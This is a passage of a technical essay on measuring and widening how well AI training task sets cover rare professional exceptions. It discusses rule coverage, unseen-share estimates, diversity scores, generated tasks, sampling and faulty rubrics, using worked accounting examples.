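A task can contain an unusual condition that never matters because the model doesn't reach that part of the job. In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) therefore measure which written rules come up during attempts. They study "skills", documents that tell a model how to do a type of work, such as editing spreadsheets. They turn each instruction into a rule with a condition and a required action. For example, when the model adds calculated values to a spreadsheet, it must use Excel formulas.

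An attempt covers this rule if the model adds a calculated value. It passes if the model uses a formula and fails if the model does the calculation elsewhere and pastes in the result. If the model never adds a calculated value, the attempt doesn't cover the rule. The measure is

coverage = (rules passed + rules failed) / (all rules).

Suppose an accounting manual has 40 rules, and the conditions for 18 of them arise while a model works through a task set. Coverage is 18/40, or 45%. Coverage is still 45% if the model follows only 13 of those 18 rules, and the five it breaks show the developer what needs more practice. The developer can't tell how the model handles the other 22 rules without new tasks.

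Tan and colleagues applied this to SkillsBench, a benchmark whose 87 tasks come with 202 skill documents. They extracted 4,283 rules and used a language model to classify which of them each attempt covered. In a sample of 359 decisions, the model agreed with human annotators on coverage 88.58% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 98.05% of the time.

| Model (harness) | Rules covered | Tasks passed |
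|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (OpenHands) | 45.5% | 40.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (OpenHands) | 43.7% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (Codex) | 43.6% | 53.3% |
| GLM 5.1 (OpenHands) | 41.6% | 37.6% |
| Opus 4.7 (Claude Code) | 38.7% | 52.9% |

More than half of the rules didn't come up in an average run, even though the documents were written for work of this kind. Configurations that passed more tasks didn't generally cover more rules, but within each configuration, successful attempts covered on average about 10 percentage points more of the rules than unsuccessful ones. This may be because models that succeed get further into the job, but differences between the tasks could also explain it.

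The same 87 tasks produced different coverage with different models, so this measure depends on both the tasks and the model. A developer could raise coverage without changing any tasks by using a model that tries more things, and would have to measure it again as training changes the model's behaviour.

The method may also miss some skipped checks. The language model that judges coverage receives only the rule and the record of the attempt. If a model posts an invoice to a closed month without checking whether the month is open, the record may not show that it was closed. The judge would then probably mark the closed-month rule as not covered, even though the model broke it. A task builder could prevent this by also giving the judge the hidden facts of the case.

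Undocumented rules don't count, so a task set could reach 100% coverage without including a type of fraud that the manual doesn't mention. Rules with disputed boundaries are also a problem. For example, a task about Jaffa Cakes covers the rule for chocolate biscuits only if Jaffa Cakes are legally biscuits, which a tribunal had to decide.

For training, it also matters whether the grader checks the rule. Hua and colleagues examined the tests for 25 public tasks in APEX-SWE, a benchmark for software work. In one task, a model must write a script that uploads a file of user records. Six tests check, among other things, that the script runs and that a non-empty file arrives in the right place, but none compares the uploaded records with the originals. In 13 of the 25 tasks, work that alters the source data can still pass every test.

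A practice task with a grader like this would involve the rule about preserving records without rewarding the model for following it. If graders checked only 10 of the 18 rules that came up in the accounting example, training could reinforce 10 of the 40 rules, or 25%, instead of 45%. It would therefore be useful to report both the share of rules that come up and the share that graders check.

### Situations that nobody has collected

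All these measures need a list of what the tasks should contain. The Good-Turing estimate, which Good published in 1953, gives the probability that the next case will be of a kind that hasn't appeared yet, without requiring a complete list. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines it for n independent draws from the same source as

estimated unseen share = f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once.

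In the earlier office with 100 unusual kinds of file, a random set of 1,000 tasks contained about 27 kinds exactly once. The estimated share of later files that belong to kinds missing from the set is therefore 27/1,000 = 2.7%, which matches the true share. To see why, suppose the builder removes one task at random and treats it as the next file to arrive. Its kind is missing from the other 999 tasks only if it appeared exactly once in the set, which is true of about 27 of the 1,000 tasks.

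*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains that Good and Turing's result extends to kinds observed any given number of times. For kinds with a single practice task, the estimated share of later files is about 2f₂/n, where f₂ is the number of kinds with two practice tasks. In the example, f₂ is also about 27, so the estimate is 5.4%. Altogether, about 8% of later files would belong to kinds that the model has practised once or never. The combined figure is probably more useful to a developer, since a single example may teach a model very little about a kind of exception.

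The estimate is fairly imprecise for small shares. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's expected squared error is at most about 0.61/n. With 1,000 tasks, the typical error is therefore at most about 2.5 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the 2.7% itself. In the office example, the standard error is smaller, about 0.9 points, so the developer could be reasonably sure that the unseen share was above zero but could not tell whether it was 2% or 4%.

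The estimate assumes random sampling, but experts choose which tasks to write. Suppose an accountant knows 60 of the 100 unusual kinds and writes ten tasks for each, plus 400 routine ones. No kind appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero, but the 40 missing kinds make up 8% of later files. If the accountant instead writes one task for each of the 60 kinds and 940 routine ones, the estimate rises to 6%, even though the same 40 kinds are missing. Removing near-duplicates from a random set causes a similar problem, because it changes how many kinds appear once.

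The estimate is better suited to collections of real records, such as those that OOAK licenses, before anyone selects or edits them. Even then, it applies only to the companies the records came from. A thousand invoices from one manufacturer may include most of the kinds found in that manufacturer's accounts but miss many found in a charity's. Invoices from the same supplier also tend to resemble one another, so they aren't fully independent.

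The result also depends on what counts as a kind. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses the same estimate for the number of rubric items still undiscovered after repeated sampling, and warns that counting paraphrases as separate items makes it too high. Likewise, if invoices from "a closed period" and "a locked month" are labeled as different kinds, more kinds will appear only once and the unseen share will look larger than it is.

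A developer with an expert-written set can avoid most of these problems by comparing it with a random sample of real files. If an accountant finds that 24 of 300 recent invoices are of kinds that no task contains, about 8% of the company's invoices are uncovered, with a standard error of 1.6 points. Only the invoices need to be a random sample, not the tasks. The developer also needs access to a company's files and somebody who can recognise an exception.

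### Scores for diversity

Labelling thousands of tasks by hand is slow, so developers often use automatic diversity scores. Many of these scores use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The simplest score is the average dissimilarity between two tasks' embeddings, taken over all pairs of tasks.

Another is the Vendi score, which can be read as the effective number of different tasks in a set. To calculate it, a program puts the similarities between n tasks in a table, divides them by n, and finds the table's eigenvalues λ_i, which show how the variation divides among independent directions. The score is

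V = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i).

Two identical tasks have a score of 1, and two completely dissimilar ones have a score of 2. For two tasks with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. When s is 0.7, the eigenvalues are 0.85 and 0.15, and the score is about 1.53.

An embedding score can undervalue an edge case. An invoice for a closed month may differ from an ordinary one only in its date. If their similarity is 0.99, the pair scores 1.03, so the exception adds almost nothing to the score. A bakery's invoice and a shipping company's might have a similarity of 0.7, which would raise the score much more, even though a clerk would post both in the same way. These similarities are made up, but experiments with mathematics problems have found the same effect.

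Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, generated two sets of 100,000 problems. One set used 10,000 example problems and 100 personas, which are descriptions of invented people that influence a problem's topic and wording. The other used 100 example problems and 10,000 personas, so its problems had more varied stories but less varied reasoning. The researchers trained models on 10,000 problems from each set and tested them on unfamiliar benchmarks.

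| Training set | Performance on unfamiliar tests | Embedding-based Vendi score | Gradient-based Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied reasoning | 54.8 | 22.0 | 63.2 |
| Varied personas | 38.2 | 24.5 | 51.9 |

The set that produced worse models had the higher embedding-based score. A task builder would make the equivalent mistake by adding hundreds of supplier names and industries and concluding that the accounting had become more varied.

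The last column shows G-Vendi, a score that Jung and colleagues developed. It uses the same formula but replaces each embedding with a gradient, which indicates how a small model's weights would have to change to make the recorded solution more probable. Two problems with different stories but the same method tend to require similar changes. Gradients may also help distinguish edge cases, because the correct solution for a closed-month invoice differs from the usual one even when the invoice looks almost the same. But professional tasks used in reinforcement learning often have no recorded solution, so a developer would first have to collect successful rollouts, and there may be none for the hardest exceptions.

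### Do these measures predict performance?

A coverage measure is useful for choosing training tasks if sets that score higher produce models that do better on held-out tasks. The most direct evidence comes from Jung and colleagues, who trained more than 300 models on different sets drawn from the same pools of generated data, which kept the quality of the examples roughly constant. They compared each diversity score with the models' results on unfamiliar benchmarks. The table shows rank correlations for sets of 100,000 mathematics problems. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score ranked the training sets in exactly the same order as the test results did.

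| Measure | Rank correlation with results on unfamiliar tests |
|---|---|
| Average dissimilarity of embeddings | 0.75 |
| Embedding-based Vendi score | 0.75 |
| Variety of reasoning skills, labelled by a language model | 0.81 |
| Gradient-based Vendi score (G-Vendi) | 0.90 |

Embedding scores were fairly informative in general, but they failed when Jung and colleagues varied the personas. Labelling the skills in each problem worked better, which is encouraging for developers who want to classify tasks by their steps. Training on 10,000 varied problems often produced better results on unfamiliar tests than training on 100,000 less varied ones. On familiar tests, the number of examples mattered more, so a developer who tests only on familiar cases could easily underestimate the value of diversity.

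These models learned by imitating solutions, and the mathematics models had only a billion weights, so the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) offers a possible link between imitation and reinforcement learning. It compares fine-tuning on widely spread examples with fine-tuning on similar ones, each followed by the same GRPO training. The proposed explanation for the benefit of varied examples is that they let the model solve more problems at least occasionally, which gives GRPO something to reinforce.

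The best evidence for pairwise coverage comes from the harness experiment by Bai and colleagues, where training on 18 balanced harnesses worked better than training on 18 random ones. A random set of 18 would miss about 11% of the pairs of versions on average. The difference could come from including the missing pairs, from practising all pairs equally often, or partly from chance. Hu and colleagues don't make a similar comparison between TEV and an equally large set that lacks the covering array.

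The number of environments was a poor predictor in the earlier comparison between projects. There is no comparable evidence for O\*NET coverage or the Good-Turing estimate. Skill Coverage has shown some practical value, but in a test that involved no training. Tan and colleagues rewrote the skill documents to emphasise rules that models had broken in failed tasks, and on average 16% of new attempts at those tasks succeeded. Some of those attempts would probably have succeeded without the rewrite.

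A vendor could also use Jung and colleagues' method to test the measures on professional work. It could draw 30 sets of 500 tasks from a large pool, choosing them so that some had high pairwise coverage, some covered many written rules, and some had high embedding scores. It would then train one copy of a small model on each set and test all 30 copies on the same exceptions. The vendor could identify a useless measure this way but could not choose between two good ones, because if the true correlation between a measure and the results were 0.8, an experiment of this size would put it between roughly 0.6 and 0.9.

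The experiment would need to report accuracy on exceptions separately, whereas Jung and colleagues averaged over whole benchmarks.

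## How can coverage be widened?

Once a developer knows which situations a task set lacks, specialists can write tasks that contain them, or language models can generate such tasks from documents or from a map of the field. The developer can also alter existing tasks, or keep the same set and change how often the model trains on each one.

| Route | What it adds | Typical cost | What it tends to miss |
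|---|---|---|---|
| Expert authorship | remembered exceptions, with an expert's answer | $200 to $2,000 per task | exceptions the experts have forgotten or never met |
| Real work records | cases as they happened | $50,000 to $1 million per deal | kinds that didn't occur in the licensed period |
| Generation from public documents | realistic files for many occupations | computing and checking | private company rules |
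| Generation from a map of the field | unusual sequences and combinations of known steps | about $27 per task in one project | steps missing from the map |
| Altered tasks | exceptions paired with ordinary cases | less than a new task, plus a check of the new answer | changes that nobody thinks of |
| Changed sampling | more practice on rare tasks already in the set | almost nothing | everything absent from the set |

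### Exceptions from memory and from files

A specialist often bases a task on a case that went wrong. An accountant may remember a new colleague posting an invoice to March even though it arrived after the March books had closed. She identifies the fact that made the usual procedure wrong and puts it where the colleague could have found it, perhaps in an email from the controller, without hinting at it in the request. Then she writes criteria for the result, such as leaving the March books unchanged. A criterion that only rewards mentioning the closed month would be weaker, because a model could mention it and still post the invoice to March.

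Experts remember some exceptions much better than others, and they mostly know the ones from their own firms. Comparing two experts' lists gives a rough estimate of how many exceptions both have missed. Suppose one accountant lists 40 exceptions and another, working separately, lists 30, with 20 exceptions appearing on both lists. The second accountant found half of the first one's exceptions, so her 30 are probably about half of the total. That suggests there are about 60 exceptions, of which the two have found 50 and missed about ten. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate is probably too low here, because both accountants are likely to remember the best-known exceptions. A third expert would probably add more exceptions if she came from another industry than if she came from the same firm.

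In legal work, an exception is often a single clause in a large collection of documents. When a company is for sale, the buyer's lawyers search its contracts in a "data room" for problems, such as a major customer's right to cancel if the company changes hands. One data room can contain many such clauses, so the work of preparing one set of files can support many grading criteria. Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, used reinforcement learning to train a model with 122 billion weights to coordinate these reviews. Harvey reports that on 50 data rooms kept out of training, the share of rubric criteria the model met rose from 29.9% to 63.0%. The gain is large, but Harvey measured it on its own test, and the average doesn't show whether the model improved at finding unusual clauses or mainly at finding routine ones.

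Real work records contain exceptions without an expert having to remember them, but most of the people who appear in them didn't agree to this use. A company can consent to licensing its own emails, but it's less clear that it can consent for an employee who told her manager about an illness, or for a client whose dispute it handled in confidence. Replacing names, as OOAK does, leaves the story intact, so a former colleague may still recognise it. Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *LEGALWORLD* that even public court judgments can contain names and addresses that researchers need to remove.

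Privacy also conflicts with coverage, because rare cases are easier to recognise than common ones. Suppose a supplier protects privacy by deleting every kind of case with fewer than five examples. In the office described earlier, where each of 100 unusual kinds makes up 1 file in 500, a sample of 1,000 files contains two of each kind on average. The rule would delete about 95 of the 100 kinds and leave the routine files almost untouched. A better compromise is for an expert to read the record and recreate the unusual case with invented people and amounts. This keeps the fact that changed the answer, though someone outside the business may still have to read the original file.

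### Tasks built around public documents

*WorkGenesis* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automates task writing by starting from real files on the public web. One language model, GLM-5.2, does every step. It starts with an occupation and its duties in O\*NET and uses the duties to search for suitable documents. It also records which files it used for earlier related tasks, so that it doesn't build similar tasks around the same files.

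A public file rarely contains enough for a whole assignment, so the model writes companion materials, then the request and a rubric, which has 42 criteria on average. In one task, a mechanical engineer must compare three guards for a metal-forming machine. The 12 files include three booklets from the US workplace safety agency, along with measurements, stopping times and budgets for a fictional factory. One guard would have to stand about 35 inches from the moving parts, but the layout leaves only 14.5, so the engineer can't recommend it in its present form. The rubric subtracts five points for claiming that the design complies with safety law, because the request leaves that decision to specialists.

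Next, a separate agent, also running on GLM-5.2, makes a trial attempt at the task with only the request, the files and the tools. The system marks the result and attributes each failure to earn full marks on a criterion to the attempt, the rubric or the task, or to more than one of them. If the attempt was at fault, the criterion stays, because a difficult requirement isn't a defect. If the rubric or the task was at fault, the model rewrites the request, the rubric or the companion files, but never the real documents.

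For example, a rubric might require the agent to convert a sister company's invoice at the internal exchange rate. If the agent uses the market rate in the trial attempt because no file contains the internal rate, the task is defective and the internal rate should be added. If the internal rate was in a file that the agent never opened, the task should stay as it is.

Marking and repair continue until the system finds no defects. If it still finds a rubric or task defect affecting the same criterion after three rounds, it discards the task and starts again. At first, it found rubric defects affecting an average of 1.66 criteria per task, and defects in the task itself affecting 0.92. Both figures fell to zero after three rounds, partly because the system accepts only tasks in which it finds no defects.

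Zhu and colleagues produced 20,000 tasks this way, spread fairly evenly over 65 occupations, including lawyers, accountants and bookkeeping clerks. They then trained a smaller model, with 35 billion weights, to imitate GLM-5.2's solutions to these tasks. Its pass rate on APEX-Agents rose from 13.4% to 25.2%. The training was supervised fine-tuning, and they leave reinforcement learning to future work. The result is good evidence that solutions to generated tasks can be worth imitating, but it doesn't test whether the rubrics would work as rewards.

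The procedure also has no step that targets rare cases, and the published scores don't separate them from ordinary work. Encouragingly, the trained model took more steps (89 instead of 41 per task on one test), which Zhu and colleagues attribute partly to more checking. Public documents also cover some exceptions better than others. Tax guidance describes many exceptions in detail, but a company's rule about late invoices is rarely on the web.

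### Maps of a field

Another way to generate tasks is to list the parts of a field and write some for each. University examiners have already done this for tax law, and they tend to test complications. *SteuerLLM* (Wind, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) generated a large set of training material from German tax examinations and drew on statutes and other legal sources to support the answers. Its 28-billion-parameter model earned 28% of the marks on 115 real examination questions. The best general model of about the same size earned 23%, and DeepSeek-R1, about 24 times as large, earned 39%.

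The training material and the test both come from examinations, so the test mainly uses familiar kinds of question. It also covers its six areas of tax law unevenly. Of the 115 questions, 100 come from corporate tax and the fundamentals of tax law, and only four concern value-added tax. A higher total score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles exceptions in the smaller areas.

*Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph that shows how the steps of a job follow one another, which a list of topics doesn't. The graph covers work that a model does by typing commands. Fan, Yu and colleagues started with 57,214 published sets of instructions, or "skills". A language model described the situations in which each skill applies and the situations it leads to, then linked skills where the result of one matches the starting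 point of another. A path of one to seven skills through the graph becomes the outline of a task. In accounting, for instance, one skill could convert a matched invoice from euros to dollars, and the next could post it or deal with a closed month.

A random walk through such a graph keeps returning to common skills. Fan and colleagues instead choose each skill with a probability proportional to 1/(u + 1), where u is the number of times earlier paths have used it. If earlier paths have used the three possible next skills nine times, four times and never, their weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 1, and their probabilities are about 8%, 15% and 77%. Rarely used skills catch up quickly, however common or rare they are in real work. The system turned 3,721 paths into 3,560 usable tasks at $27.30 each, or about $97,000 in total.

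Fan and colleagues also made tasks from single skills and from random combinations of skills, then trained copies of a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate solutions to each set of tasks.

| Outline of each task | Terminal-Bench 1.0 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tasks that a test model failed in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill | 25.4% | 21.3% | 16% |
| Random combination of skills | 30.8% | 25.8% | 27% |
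| Path through the graph | 33.8% | 29.6% | 38% |

Combining skills clearly helped. The graph improved on random combinations by only three or four points, which is close to the margin of error. Its tasks were also harder, so difficulty could explain part of the gain.

Many exceptions become visible only when information from two systems is combined. The accounting software may show an ordinary invoice while an email shows that the supplier now belongs to the same group. DIVE and EnvFactory, discussed earlier, also generate tasks for simulated tools, but *CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) focuses on connections between separate systems. It joins the systems through things they share, such as a person or a city, and aligns their records so that a hotel has the same address in the booking system and on the map. It then runs a reference solution to confirm that the task can be done. To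 create an edge case, a builder would have to break this consistency on purpose, in one known place.

Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, so their results are more directly relevant here. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-weight model, one on tasks within single systems and the other on tasks that spanned several. The copy trained across systems scored 20.0% on a test of general assistance, compared with 15.4% for the other copy. It also did better on customer service, with 11.5% compared with 8.8%, but the original model had also scored 11.5%. On a shopping test, it was ahead by 0.8 points, or about one task.

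Training also raised success by 16 points on pairs of familiar systems that the model had never practised together, compared with 28 points on pairs it had practised. This transfer to new combinations is useful but far from complete.

One of CrossEnv's quality checks tends to exclude rare cases that the model usually fails. Yu and colleagues keep a task only if a model solves it in at least two of five attempts. A routine task with a 96% success rate almost always passes, but a task with a 20% success rate passes only about 26% of the time, and one with a 5% success rate about 2% of the time. If 10% of the candidate tasks were exceptions that the model solves 20% of the time, and the rest were routine, the exceptions would make up less than 3% of the final set. A developer could avoid this by asking an expert to check the rejected tasks.

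LegalWorld simulates a whole civil case in five stages: consultation, drafting, trial, appeal papers and appeal hearing. Zuo and colleagues built it from 75,309 Chinese disputes for which both the original judgment and the appeal judgment were public. A model extracts the facts, claims, evidence and findings from each pair, and language models play the clients, lawyers and judges. A mistake in the complaint carries over into the trial. The clients differ in four traits, including how willing they are to disclose facts, so a lawyer with a secretive client may have to ask for a fact that changes the advice. Tasks that supply a complete case file don't exercise this skill.

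The judgments cover more than 500 types of dispute, and all of them led to a full appeal hearing, so they probably include more doubtful cases than a lawyer's normal workload. However, a complete run takes about 500,000 tokens, and the published experiments used 100 cases from the 20 most common types. Zuo and colleagues also acknowledge that the simulation simplifies exceptional procedural events, and they list counterclaims and objections to the court's jurisdiction among those still to be added.

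LegalWorld offers only limited evidence about training. After a simulated case, a model wrote a short note about what it had learned, and the lawyer received such notes in later cases of the same type. The average score rose from 61.56 to 65.29. On cases that hadn't contributed to the notes, it rose by 2.34 points. This shows that the simulated cases contain reusable lessons, but because the model's weights didn't change, it doesn't show how well a model would learn those lessons through reinforcement learning.

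### Changing one fact

A builder can often turn an ordinary task into an edge case by changing one fact. For example, an outside supplier's invoice for €10,000 is dated 28 March and arrives on 4 April, when the March books are still open. The market rate is $1.10 per euro, and the correct entry is $11,000 in March.

| Change | Correct result |
|---|---|
| March closed on 3 April | leave March alone and follow the company's rule for late invoices |
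| The supplier is a sister company, and the internal rate is $1.08 | post $10,800 to March |
| The supplier has a different name | post $11,000 to March, as before |
| The exchange rate is missing | get it from the source named in the company manual, or ask |
| Somebody already posted the same invoice on 2 April | don't post it again |
| The order is for €9,000 | hold the invoice and ask the buyer which amount is right |

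The last three changes remove a record, add a duplicate and introduce a contradiction. A builder can also combine changes, for example by making the late invoice come from a sister company, and use a covering array to choose the combinations. The builder needs to recheck the correct answer for each version, since two changes may interact.

Pairs of tasks prevent simple shortcuts from scoring well. If half of the tasks have an open month and half a closed one, a model that always posts to March gets 50% right, as does one that always refers the invoice to the controller. Only a model that checks the month can get 100%. With closed months this common, the benefit of checking would also far outweigh a small penalty for the extra step.

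The check has to depend on the fact itself. If the closing calendar appears only in the tasks where March is closed, a model can learn to refer every invoice that comes with a calendar. Both versions should therefore include the calendar, with different dates. The harmless change of name similarly penalises a model that treats anything unusual as a problem.

An equal mix of ordinary and altered invoices is also unlike real work. If the model starts referring 5% of ordinary invoices to the controller, an office with 9,500 of them would get 475 needless questions, which could easily cost more money than the errors the model avoids. A developer can limit this by keeping plenty of ordinary tasks in the training set and testing on a realistic mix.

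### How often to practise each task

Oversampling makes the model practise rare tasks more often than their share of the set would dictate. Suppose a training run has room for 4,800 groups of rollouts on 1,000 tasks, 20 of which are exceptions. Equal sampling gives each task about five groups. If the developer reserves 20% of the groups for the exceptions, each exception gets 48 groups, and each ordinary task still gets about four. With eight rollouts per group, however, the model would attempt each exception 384 times and might memorise it. It would be safer to make several altered versions of each exception and divide the extra practice among them.

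An adaptive curriculum changes the choice of tasks as the model improves. Methods like GRPO learn only from groups of attempts with mixed results, so an obvious approach is to prefer tasks that the model solves about half the time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a 50% success rate, 0.16 at 20% and about 0.04 at 96%.

McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Manifold Bandits*, argue that difficulty alone is a poor guide for choosing problems, because it can concentrate practice on common types. Their method arranges problems in a tree according to how the model represents them internally. It estimates which branches currently give the most varied results, then works down the tree to choose each problem. The results on each problem also update the estimate for its branch, which affects how often the method picks similar problems.

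The experiments used about 17,000 mathematics problems and models of 4 and 8 billion weights. Compared with uniform sampling, the adaptive methods raised the share of problems with mixed results by roughly 40%. The tree method gave rare types more practice than selection by difficulty alone did. But no method was best on every test. The tree method did well on science questions, which were outside the training subject, but lost some accuracy on several ordinary mathematics tests.

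The most aggressive method, dynamic sampling, keeps drawing problems until it has a full batch of problems with mixed results. It performed poorly on Chinese mathematics tests, which resemble only a small part of the training set. McKenzie and colleagues suspect this is because the software skips surplus problems once a batch is full, which can filter out rare types disproportionately. A developer might not notice this, since every remaining problem produces a useful update.

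The tree may be less helpful for office work. "Post the attached invoice" is the same request whether the month is open or closed, and the difference may be in a file the model hasn't opened yet. A tree built from the requests would put both tasks on the same branch. If the builder has labelled the exceptions, sampling by label is simpler and probably more reliable.

The order of training tasks can also matter. Yu and colleagues trained first on two connected systems, then on more systems, and then on more fields of business. This produced higher success at every level than mixing all the tasks from the start, with similar amounts of computing. The two training runs also differed in other settings, so the order may not explain all of the difference.

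### Can a model write about exceptions it doesn't know?

The main objection to generated tasks is that they repeat what the generating model has already learned. A model that has not learned about an exception is unlikely to generate a task about it, and if it does so by accident, it may supply the wrong answer. Thousands of generated tasks could look varied and still all leave out the same exceptions. The problem is worse when one model writes the tasks, solves them and judges the results, as GLM-5.2 does in WorkGenesis.

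The WorkGenesis scores are consistent with this objection. Training raised the smaller model to 25.2% on APEX-Agents, still below GLM-5.2's 29.7%, and it also trailed GLM-5.2 on the other two tests. This result is valuable to someone who wants a cheaper model, but it gives less reason to think that a developer with the strongest model available could improve that model further by training it on its own tasks and solutions. However, a model that imitates solutions would usually be expected to fall short of its teacher, so the scores don't show that the tasks themselves are lacking.

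The generating model can learn about an exception by reading about it, but only if it recognises that the unusual passage matters. A court judgment or a tax authority's notice can supply both a rule the model didn't know and the correct answer. WorkGenesis derives its tasks from public files, but a model that overlooks an exception in a file will probably leave it out of the rubric as well.

A stronger reply is that ignorance causes only some of the errors. When a model knows a rule but skips the check, a task about a well-known exception is useful practice because it rewards the check. In reinforcement learning, the grader can also be more reliable than the model that wrote the task. For example, a program like TEV's, which has the correct version of the files, can recognise a correct repair that no existing model can make.

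These replies don't help with unwritten rules or a new type of fraud, but combining several routes does, provided they miss different things. In the office with 100 unusual kinds of file, suppose the generating model can write tasks for only 80 of them. However many tasks it writes, the other 20 kinds, or 4% of the files, stay uncovered. An accountant who knows 60 of the 100 kinds, independently of which ones the model covers, would recognise about 12 of the missing 20, which cuts the uncovered share to 1.6%. The gain would be smaller if the accountant learned the exceptions from textbooks that were also in the model's training data. It therefore makes sense to use generated tasks for the exceptions in public sources and to pay experts for tasks on those they have seen only at work.

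### Which 50 tasks to add

Suppose a developer can afford 50 new tasks for an accounts department. An automated diagnosis such as TRACE's can find weaknesses that cause many failures, but it doesn't take into account what each failure costs. For each kind of invoice, the expected loss is

L = n × (1 − s) × c,

where n is the number of invoices of that kind, s is the model's success rate and c is the cost of an error. The table uses invented figures for 10,000 invoices.

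| Kind of invoice | Number | Success rate | Cost of an error | Expected loss | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed bank details (fraud) | 2 | 50% | $20,000 | $20,000 | 25 |
| Duplicate | 50 | 60% | $600 | $12,000 | 15 |
| Closed month | 48 | 25% | $250 | $9,000 | 9 |
| Foreign invoice from a sister company | 100 | 40% | $100 | $6,000 | 1 |
| Routine | 9,500 | 96% | $10 | $3,800 | 0 |
| Partly illegible | 300 | 90% | $20 | $600 | 0 |

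The last column is also based on the assumption that each new task removes 5% of the remaining errors of its kind. The best plan is then to add each task where the remaining loss is greatest. The first ten tasks go to changed bank details, which brings the loss from those errors just below the $12,000 loss from duplicates. After that, some tasks go to duplicates, then some to closed months, and finally some to the sister company.

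With this plan, the 50 tasks save about $24,500 for every 10,000 invoices. Choosing tasks in proportion to frequency would assign nearly all of them to routine invoices and save about $3,500. Dividing them equally among the six kinds would save about $18,000, so a developer with only rough estimates can still get most of the benefit by including some tasks of every kind. At the usual price, 50 tasks cost $10,000 to $100,000. One company might take years to recover that amount, but a developer with many customers could recover it quickly.

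The number of frauds is the least reliable figure in the table. If there were one fraud per 10,000 invoices instead of two, the best plan would give fraud 15 tasks instead of 25. The 5% assumption is also doubtful, because 25 tasks about the same fraud may be so similar that the later ones add little. If the model failed a kind of invoice every time, it would first need easier versions or separate practice on the missing step.

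Training may not be the best remedy for the most expensive error. A company can instead require an employee to phone the supplier at a known number whenever bank details change, before sending any money. If that rule prevents nearly all of the fraud losses, the same calculation allocates 23 tasks to duplicates, 17 to closed months, 9 to sister companies and 1 to routine invoices.

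## What happens when tasks or graders for rare cases are wrong?

A developer who buys 25 tasks about changed bank details benefits only if the graders reward the right response. A task with a wrong answer key can be worse than no task, because it can train the model out of a correct habit it learned earlier.

### Why errors gather at the edges

Experts tend to write rubrics with the usual case in mind. An accountant writing criteria for 1,000 invoices will probably reuse a template. A criterion such as "posts the invoice to the month on the document" is right for every invoice except those from a closed month.

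Rubric errors in rare cases are hard to notice. If the rubric for a routine invoice names the wrong tax code, a model that normally gets 96% of these invoices right will lose marks on nearly every attempt, and somebody will look into it. But if the rubric for a closed-month invoice requires an entry in the closed month, a model that usually makes that mistake will get a normal-looking score. A model that rarely handles closed months correctly will also usually make the mistake in every rollout of a group, so there may be no correct attempt to expose the error.

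Experts also disagree more when a question calls for judgement. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models grade legal answers, mainly under Chinese law. When two people independently chose the better of two answers, they agreed about 96% of the time on drafting tasks but only 65% on analysis, such as weighing evidence. These figures are rough because the check covered 5% of the 1,331 pairs.

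If a builder drops every task on which two experts disagree, the task set loses a larger share of its exceptional tasks than of its routine ones. For example, if experts disagree on 5% of routine tasks and 40% of exceptional ones, a set that starts with 10% exceptional tasks ends with less than 7%.

A high average agreement rate can also hide grading errors on rare cases. In a trial, the model that marks APEX-Accounting agreed with experts on 97% of the criteria. If 5% of the criteria concerned exceptions, agreement on those could be as low as 40%, which would happen if all the disagreements fell on them.

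### A rubric that omits the exception

Suppose a March invoice arrives after the March books have closed, and the company wants such invoices sent to the controller. The rubric comes from the template and gives equal weight to the supplier account, entry in March, amount, tax code and supporting document. A corrected rubric would give full marks for sending the invoice to the controller and none for posting it.

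| Rollout | Reward, template rubric | Minus average (0.7) | Reward, corrected rubric | Minus average (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: posts to March, no other errors | 1.0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.25 |
| B: posts to March, wrong tax code | 0.8 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| C: posts to March, no document | 0.8 | +0.1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| D: checks the calendar, sends invoice and document to the controller | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1.0 | +0.75 |

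The template rubric penalizes the only correct rollout the most. The penalty also applies to the calendar check in that rollout, so the model may become less likely to check the calendar for other invoices.

It doesn't take many such errors to do harm. In the earlier comparison of two posting procedures, checking the month had an advantage of q − k, where q is the share of tasks with a closed month and k is the penalty for the extra step. If a share e of the closed-month graders reward the wrong answer, the advantage falls to

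q(1 − 2e) − k,

because each faulty task cancels a sound one. With 20 closed-month tasks in a set of 1,000 and a 1% penalty, the advantage reaches zero when e is 25%. Five bad graders, or 0.5% of the set, are enough to remove the incentive to check.

A rubric can also omit a prohibition, which may be why the Nemotron model trained on documents broke more rules than before.

### Defects that builders have found

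GDP.pdf is a Surge AI test with 100 questions about professional documents, where an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. Mehta and Chen had AI models audit its rubrics using Nemotron's answers from before and after training. The models judged 49 criteria to be broken, and the researchers excluded them. They regraded another 27 with a clearer instruction.

| Rubrics | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
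|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 10.4% | 24.2% | 13.8 |
| Corrected | 12.4% | 31.0% | 18.6 |

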